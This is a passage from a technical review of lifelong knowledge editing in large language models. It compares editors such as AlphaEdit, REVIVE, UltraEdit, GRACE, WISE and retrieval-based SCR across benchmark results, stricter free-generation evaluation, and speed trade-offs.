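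AlphaEdit's performance also depends on the model's design. It scored 99.8 for efficacy on Qwen2.5-3B but below 50 on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that differently arranged matrices and an extra normalization step in these models break the method's assumptions.

### Protecting the strongest directions

AlphaEdit uses a sample of text to estimate what to protect, while Zhang and colleagues analysed the weight matrix directly. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple maps σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, each of which takes the part of the input along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. When they rebuilt LLaMA3-8B's feed-forward matrices from only the maps with the largest σᵢ, which together made up 5% of the sum of all σᵢ, the model recovered about 63% of its performance on GLUE tasks. Random changes of equal size did severe damage when applied to the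 directions with the largest σᵢ and almost none when applied to those with the smallest.

MEMIT's edits disturb these directions. During 2,000 edits, made in 20 rounds of 100, the strongest directions turned until they were nearly perpendicular to where they had started. The timing suggests this may not be the whole explanation, because performance deteriorated from about round 10, while the strongest directions as a group shifted sharply only after about round 15.

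Zhang and colleagues built REVIVE on this analysis, and it works on top of another editor. It expresses each update in terms of the original matrix's singular directions and deletes any component that involves a dominant input or output direction. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, REVIVE raised MEMIT's efficacy from 62.3 to 95.6 and its neighbourhood score from 48.1 to 62.2, still below the unedited model's neighbourhood score of 89.7. Across the editors they tried, models with REVIVE kept about 86% of their GLUE performance on average. In GPT-J, the weight norm reached 163 with REVIVE, compared with 20,947 under MEMIT alone.

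Over 20,000 edits, efficacy was on average 75% higher with REVIVE than without it. But the edits came in rounds of 100, with one weight change per round, so the model went through only 200 successive changes. The result is therefore weaker evidence about 20,000 separate corrections than the edit count suggests.

### Normalizing across the whole run

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) dropped the search for a subject's key and a target value. For each edit, it records the input to the matrix being edited, taken at the answer's position, and the gradient of the error with respect to the matrix's output, which shows how the output should move. It then standardizes every entry of both vectors by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation over all edits so far, a step called lifelong normalization. Finally, it computes the weight change by solving a least-squares problem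 with a penalty on large changes. If gradients grow as the model changes, the running standard deviation also grows, which limits the size of the updates.

Gu, Chen and colleagues report that UltraEdit can make up to 1 million edits with high accuracy, by far the longest run for any editor discussed here. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that UltraEdit's normalization makes such runs possible. When they removed normalization from UltraEdit and two other editors, performance collapsed immediately.

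They also found that early edits can help later ones. They applied the second half of a sequence once after the first half and once to a fresh model. The later edits did better after the first half, even though the model had by then received twice as many edits. Their explanation is that a fresh run has to estimate the mean and spread of the gradients from a few edits, so its first updates are badly scaled, while a run that has already made edits starts with good estimates.

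The proof assumes that all edits come from the same distribution and that the gradients' statistics drift more and more slowly. Small updates keep the drift slow, which in turn keeps the updates well scaled, so the proof explains how a run stays stable better than how it becomes stable. It also gives no reason to expect that edits of one kind will prepare a model for edits of another.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared several of these editors under harsher conditions, making 20,877 CounterFact edits one at a time. The scores use CounterFact's usual measure, where chance is about 50.

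| Llama3-8B after 20,877 single edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 7.18 | 9.39 | 89.79 |
| MEMIT | 50.95 | 50.95 | 49.05 |
| RECT | 49.91 | 49.91 | 50.09 |
| PRUNE | 49.88 | 49.87 | 50.13 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.27 | 58.75 | 49.98 |
| UltraEdit | 60.06 | 52.90 | 43.88 |
| Rescaled values (Liu, Zhu and colleagues) | 97.95 | 82.71 | 60.44 |

UltraEdit did much worse here than its million-edit result would suggest. One likely reason is the schedule. Ma and colleagues split their runs of 20,000 edits into 200 steps, so the normalization had about 100 edits to work with at a time. Rescaling the values preserved nearly all the edits, but the model still lost about three-quarters of its margin over chance on neighbouring facts.

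### Matching the batch solution at every step

The MEMIT paper had already shown that an editor can write 10,000 facts into a model in one batch. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* gives a rule for sequential editing under which the weights after each edit are the same as if all the edits so far had been made in one batch, so their order doesn't matter.

The starting point is MEMIT's compromise, applied to all j edits made so far and always measured from the original weights W₀. The best total change Δⱼ minimises

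λ₁‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

where K and V hold the keys and values of all j edits, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight given to new and old facts. Write rᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ for the gap between the value that edit i wants and the one the original model returns. The solution is Δⱼ = BⱼAⱼ⁻¹, with

Aⱼ = λ₁Σkᵢkᵢᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ and Bⱼ = λ₁Σrᵢkᵢᵀ

When another edit arrives, with key k and gap r, A gains the term λ₁kkᵀ and B gains λ₁rkᵀ. So Δⱼ₊₁Aⱼ₊₁ = ΔⱼAⱼ + λ₁rkᵀ. Replacing Aⱼ with Aⱼ₊₁ − λ₁kkᵀ and multiplying by the inverse of Aⱼ₊₁ gives

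Δⱼ₊₁ = Δⱼ + λ₁(r − Δⱼk)kᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹

The term Δⱼk is what earlier edits contribute to the output for this key. The rule subtracts it and adds only what is missing. The rule doesn't need a list of past edits, because A summarises them and stays the same size however many there are.

The paper also derives worst-case limits on how much t edits can add to the norm. The limit grows in proportion to t for editors that ignore past edits, and with the logarithm of t for editors that penalise disturbing past edits, such as AlphaEdit. It is constant for the new rule. With all constants set to 1, the limits at 10,000 edits are 5,000, about 10.2 and 1, respectively.

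A layer with a single weight shows where these numbers come from. Let every key, K₀K₀ᵀ and every edit's gap equal 1. An editor that ignores past edits adds 1/2 to the weight each time, which comes to 5,000 after 10,000 edits. One that penalises disturbing past edits adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, for a total of about 8.8. Under the new rule, the total after t edits is t/(t + 1), which never reaches 1.

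The linear limit is compatible with the exponential growth that Liu, Zhu and colleagues derived because the two results rest on different assumptions. The linear limit assumes that keys and gaps never exceed a fixed size. If the gaps grow in proportion to the matrix, each edit adds a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount, so growth becomes exponential. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* acknowledges that this can happen near collapse. In its experiments, the norm under MEMIT with a penalty for past edits rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, as the model's accuracy fell. A logarithmic limit with fixed constants would not allow such a rise. The new rule avoids this feedback when it takes both keys and gaps from the original weights, since edits then can't enlarge them.

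The main test used 10,000 edits, one at a time, and counted only top-choice answers as correct. These are the results for the MEMIT version of the rule:

| Qwen3-8B | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 CounterFact edits | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 CounterFact edits | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 zsRE edits | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 |
| 10,000 zsRE edits | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 |

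The model lost little general ability and kept most of its edits. On CounterFact, however, only about half of the edits carried over to paraphrases, even early in the run. The norm of the most affected layer rose from 170 to 212 between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits.

Even an unedited model scores low on this locality scale, so Qwen3-8B's score of 8.8 after 10,000 edits is less bad than it looks. The paper has no score for unedited Qwen3-8B. The closest comparison is Liu, Liu and Li's figure of about 14 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. If the 8B model starts near there, it lost a little over a third of its correct answers on neighbouring facts, and about half of that loss came within the first 1,000 edits. LLaMA3-8B did better, scoring 20.8 after 10,000 edits with the AlphaEdit version of the rule. Editors that leave its weights unchanged scored up to 21.6.

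In practice, updating both the weights and the inverse of A recursively let rounding errors build up, and efficacy on Qwen3-8B ended at 81.2. The 91.3 in the table matches the version that recomputes the weights from W₀ after every edit, which also matched batch editing on every score. That version survives a long sequence because it solves the whole problem again each time, using the original weights and a running summary of the edits, instead of editing an already edited model.

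Exact equivalence also requires the keys and gaps to stay fixed. They do when an editor changes one layer, or several layers independently, as in the main test. MEMIT's usual procedure violates this condition because changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next. With that procedure, the rule scored 89.7 on CounterFact when it took target values from the original model and 93.8 when it took them from the edited one, compared with 92.1 for a true batch. The method can therefore still work in this case, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

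## What edited models keep under stricter tests, 2025–2026

Most of the scores so far measure whether a model picks the right next word, or only whether it assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In actual use, a model has to write the whole answer and then stop. Several groups tested edited models this way in 2025 and 2026, and most editing methods did much worse.

Many earlier tests used a shortcut called teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester joins the question and the correct answer into one text, runs the model over it once, and records which word the model predicts at each position in the answer. The model therefore always sees the correct earlier words, whereas in free generation it sees only the question and what it has written so far.

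Suppose an edit should make a model name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize, but the model answers "Albert Einstein" in free generation, which scores zero. Under teacher forcing, it gets "Wilhelm" wrong, but when given "Wilhelm Conrad" it may well predict "Röntgen" and get part of the score. Teacher forcing also fixes the answer's length, so the test misses anything the model would have added.

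### How much the scoring matters

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored the same edits with the usual method and a more realistic one. They built QAEdit from three existing question-answering datasets, with 19,249 questions in total, and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. For the usual scoring, they gave the model only the question, used teacher forcing, cut the output to the length of the correct answer, and measured the share of matching tokens. For the realistic scoring, they put a task instruction before the question, let the model write until it stopped on its own, and had another language model judge the answer.

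The table shows reliability (efficacy) for Llama-3-8b. The ROME results are for r-ROME, the corrected version. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. GRACE and WISE keep their edits outside the original weights.

| Llama-3-8b on QAEdit, % correct | Single edits, usual scoring | Single edits, realistic | 1,000 in sequence, usual scoring | 1,000 in sequence, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 | 92.5 | 22.9 |
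| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 36.8 | 2.2 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 52.6 | 7.2 |

Across three models and six editors, single edits averaged 95.6% under the usual scoring and 38.9% under realistic scoring. Scores on zsRE fell almost as much, from 95.6% to 43.8%, so little of the drop comes from the new questions.

Yang and colleagues changed one part of the scoring at a time on 3,000 questions to see how each affected the results. With the instruction in place, replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowered MEMIT's score from 90.7% to 78.6%. On the stricter judge's scale, letting the model decide when to stop lowered it from 70.4% to 52.9%. For every editor but GRACE, cutting off the answers had inflated the score more than teacher forcing had. Edited models often wrote the right answer and then repeated it or added something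 false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of these models had learned the fact but couldn't finish the answer properly, so the realistic score somewhat understates what they had learned, though it is still a fair measure of what a user would get.

ROME and MEMIT fail after 1,000 edits regardless of the scoring, since both had already dropped below 12% on all three models under teacher forcing. By contrast, r-ROME kept nearly all of its 5,000 CounterFact edits in an earlier run on GPT-J. The CounterFact measure is more lenient, but the model probably matters too, because GPT-J has also held up better under AlphaEdit than Llama3-8B.

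The realistic scores after 1,000 edits averaged 9.3%, mostly because of FT-M, which averaged 40.5%. The other editors together averaged under 3%. But FT-M preserved at most about a fifth of the models' answers to unrelated questions.

MEMIT did best when it inserted all 1,000 facts in one batch, but even then it scored below 30%. The 2026 rule that reproduces batch editing one edit at a time prevents damage from the order of edits, but its result can't be more usable than that of the batch.

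### Half a million real changes

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested editing methods on facts that people had added or changed in Wikidata, a public database. They compared snapshots from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs covering eight periods. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, also includes paraphrases, related facts that should stay the same, and questions that combine two updated facts. Before any updates, the five models they studied failed on about 82% of the questions.

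On Llama-2-7b, ROME, r-ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE avoided collapse, but by 10,000 updates, about 2% of the benchmark, its accuracy had fallen back to the unedited model's level.

Retrieval did far better. Thede and colleagues stored each question with its answer, looked up the two entries most similar to an incoming question, and put them in the prompt. Accuracy on the updates was almost perfect, as expected, since the store contained the test questions themselves. Accuracy was 78.64% on paraphrases and 66.16% on questions worded in the style of characters such as a detective or a pirate. But accuracy on paraphrases of older updates declined as the store filled up.

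Retrieval barely helped with two-step questions. For example, answering "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" requires one fact linking podcasts to the iPod and another linking the iPod to Apple. The iPod does not appear in the question, so the search is unlikely to find the second fact. It found both facts for only 10% of such questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them.

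Thede and colleagues also tried continued fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original ones fixed. This worked well for about 100,000 updates, but then accuracy fell to its starting level or below. When they blended the newly trained matrices with the earlier ones after each period, the model forgot little and kept learning new facts through the whole benchmark. Fine-tuning had an easier schedule than ROME. ROME edits one fact at a time, while fine-tuning had only eight rounds of training, one per period, each with ten passes over that period's facts. The comparison is therefore good evidence about how to keep a model current, but weaker evidence about how each method handles single corrections.

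### AlphaEdit in free generation

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaEdit, which the previous two studies did not. AlphaEdit steers its changes away from directions that existing facts use. The main models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The paper also reports further checks on Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B.

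They compared eleven methods:

- ROME, MEMIT, PMET, RECT, AlphaEdit, MEND and FT-L (a form of fine-tuning) change the original weights.
- AdaLoRA and WISE train additional weights.
- GRACE and SCR keep edits in an external memory. SCR, short for Selective Contextual Reasoning, retrieves stored facts and adds the relevant ones to the prompt.

Ren and colleagues made edits in sequence and tested the models after 1, 10 and 100 edits, and again after applying the full dataset. For zsRE, the full dataset has more than 1,000 edits, and probably about 1,300, because the scores move in steps of roughly 0.08 percentage points. The models answered in free generation, and another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the answers. It agreed with human judges on 96% of 250 sampled cases.

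| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after all zsRE edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 2.70 | 2.40 | 14.26 | 3.68 |
| ROME, MEMIT and MEND (same scores) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RECT | 5.76 | 4.77 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.49 | 55.50 | 8.38 | 8.58 |
| WISE | 2.84 | 2.46 | 10.30 | 2.35 |
| GRACE | 60.34 | 2.69 | 10.91 | 3.33 |
| SCR | 84.40 | 75.56 | 16.03 | 46.41 |

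The editing methods lost reliability at very different rates. MEND's reliability had fallen to zero by 10 edits. ROME's was 73% after 10 edits and 2% after 50. MEMIT's was still 71% after 500 edits but zero after 1,000. AlphaEdit's declined slowly, from 80% after 500 edits to 74% after 1,000 and 69% at the end.

AlphaEdit's locality of 8.38 is low partly because the unedited model scored only 14.26, but the edited model still lost about two-fifths of its correct answers to unrelated questions. It could usually state an edited fact, but its portability score means that it could rarely use the fact in an inference. On a second dataset, built around popular Wikipedia subjects, locality fell from 30.19 to 1.33, and reliability was only 30.51.

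AlphaEdit's results also depended heavily on the model. After all the zsRE edits, its reliability was 28.05 on Llama-2-13B and close to zero on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, where changing its penalty on large updates didn't help. Even single edits can fail when the facts are harder. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) edited models on medical exam questions that the models had got wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and the model then gave wrong answers to 13% to 24% of the off-topic questions it had previously answered correctly.

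Edits can also fail in models that reason before answering. After sequential zsRE edits (apparently 100, judging by the whole-number reliability scores), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 46 for reliability and 7.62 for portability with AlphaEdit, compared with 90 and 45.26 with SCR. In one case, an edit was meant to make the model name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a false answer chosen for the test. The model began with Dagobert, but then reasoned about Frankish kings for several paragraphs and settled on Clovis I.

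The model's mathematical reasoning, however, held up well under AlphaEdit. Its average score on five sets of mathematics problems was 53.47 before editing and 53.12 after 100 AlphaEdit edits, but zero after 100 ROME edits. Ren and colleagues' general conclusion that weight edits consistently damage core abilities is therefore too strong for AlphaEdit at this number of edits. The tests stopped at 100 edits, so they don't show what happens after 1,000.

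One result suggests that longer runs cause hidden damage. When Ren and colleagues combined retrieval with a Llama-3.1-8B model that had undergone all the AlphaEdit edits, reliability was 81.9, close to the 84.4 that retrieval achieved with the unedited model. But portability was only 26.8, compared with 46.4 for the unedited model. The edited model could repeat a fact from its prompt almost as well as the unedited one but was much worse at drawing inferences from it.

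### Are edits amplified where the signal is weak?

Ren and colleagues propose a general reason for such damage. The vectors inside a model vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If a direction has singular value σₖ across n text samples, the typical size of the signal along it is σₖ/√n. An edit that shifts the vector by cₖ in that direction causes a relative change of

Rₖ = √n|cₖ|/σₖ

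For example, a shift of 0.1 is negligible in a direction where the signal typically has size 100, but it is ten times the signal where the typical size is 0.01. If successive edits push the same way, the relative change grows in proportion to the number of edits.

The formula is sound, but it doesn't show that these weak directions affect the model's answers. As evidence that they do, Ren and colleagues report that reliability fell as amplification rose for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86). AlphaEdit showed no clear relationship (−0.20, p = 0.60). Each correlation uses only about nine points along a run, and anything that grows with the number of edits, including the weight norm, would also correlate with falling reliability.

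Comparing editors weakens the argument further. After one edit to Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit's changes exceeded the normal signal in nearly all directions in most of the layers that Ren and colleagues measured. MEND's changes did so in fewer than 1% of directions, yet MEND collapsed first and AlphaEdit lasted longest. Some of the measured shift may also not come from the edits. In layer 30, AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME all shifted the vectors by an average of 9.00, with the same spread, although they compute different weight changes.

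A different measurement in the same paper tracks the failures more closely. Ren and colleagues compared the ten strongest directions in layer 30 before and after editing, where a score of 1 means the two sets line up and 0 means they are perpendicular. With ROME, the score was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, while reliability fell from 73% to 2%. With AlphaEdit, it was still 0.96 after all the edits. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that protecting the strongest directions of the weight matrix helps a model survive repeated editing.

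Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis that depends on small changes and stable directions, and they acknowledge that weak directions drift quickly during sequential editing. They also say that large amplification doesn't by itself mean a model will fail, and that their results are no reason to reject weight editing altogether.

### Keeping edits outside the weights

The 2023 survey had found that methods that leave the model's weights unchanged stay stable over many edits. One such method, GRACE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced, adds a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a key (the vector that reaches the layer for the edited question), a value trained to produce the new answer, and a radius. When a question's vector falls within an entry's radius of the key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise the model runs as usual.

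GRACE gives a new edit its own entry if it is far from all existing keys. If the edit falls near an entry with the same answer, GRACE widens that entry's radius, and if the answers differ, it splits the region between them. Edits therefore can't build up in a shared matrix, but a paraphrase often lands outside the radius. *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRACE's reliability was 0.97 and its generalization 0.08 after 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B. The same problem probably explains GRACE's failure in Yang and colleagues' realistic test, where an added instruction changed the vector for every question.

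WISE copies the second matrix of one feed-forward layer and edits only the copy, called the side memory. For each question, it measures how differently the copy and the original respond, and uses the copy when the difference is large enough. The original matrix stays unchanged, but the edits share the copy and can overwrite one another there. Xu and colleagues found that after 3,000 edits, reliability on the first 50 had fallen by an average of 36%. The mechanism that chooses between the two matrices can also fail. In Yang and colleagues' test, Llama-3-8b preserved only 10.4% of its answers to unrelated questions after 1,000 WISE edits, which suggests that many of those questions went to the side memory.

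Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so damage can't accumulate in them, but finding the right entry gets harder as the store grows. SCR's reliability on Llama-3.1-8B was 95.0 with 100 stored facts and 84.8 with 1,000. Its portability of about 46 can't be compared directly with the poor two-step results on WikiBigEdit, because portability also covers aliases and reverse relations, which may need only one stored fact instead of the two that WikiBigEdit questions need.

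### The case for speed

The main argument for editing weights is that it adds no delay when the model answers. In Ren and colleagues' measurements with 1,000 facts, an answer took 0.83 seconds with AlphaEdit and 1.75 seconds with SCR. AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds per edit, while adding a fact to SCR's store took almost no time. On these figures, AlphaEdit saves computing time once the model answers more than about 15 questions per edit, which a widely used model would do easily.

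That time saving is useful only if the answers are good enough, and weight editors aren't the only fast option. On WikiBigEdit, fine-tuning with blended matrices also added no delay, and it outperformed every editor that Thede and colleagues tested.

None of these three comparisons includes UltraEdit, which rescales its updates using statistics from the whole run, or the editors of 2026. These editors may not fail as ROME and MEMIT did, since the batch-equivalent rule left most of Qwen3-8B's general ability intact after 10,000 edits. But the top-choice accuracy used to test that rule doesn't measure whether a model would use an edited fact in an inference or finish its answer without adding something false.
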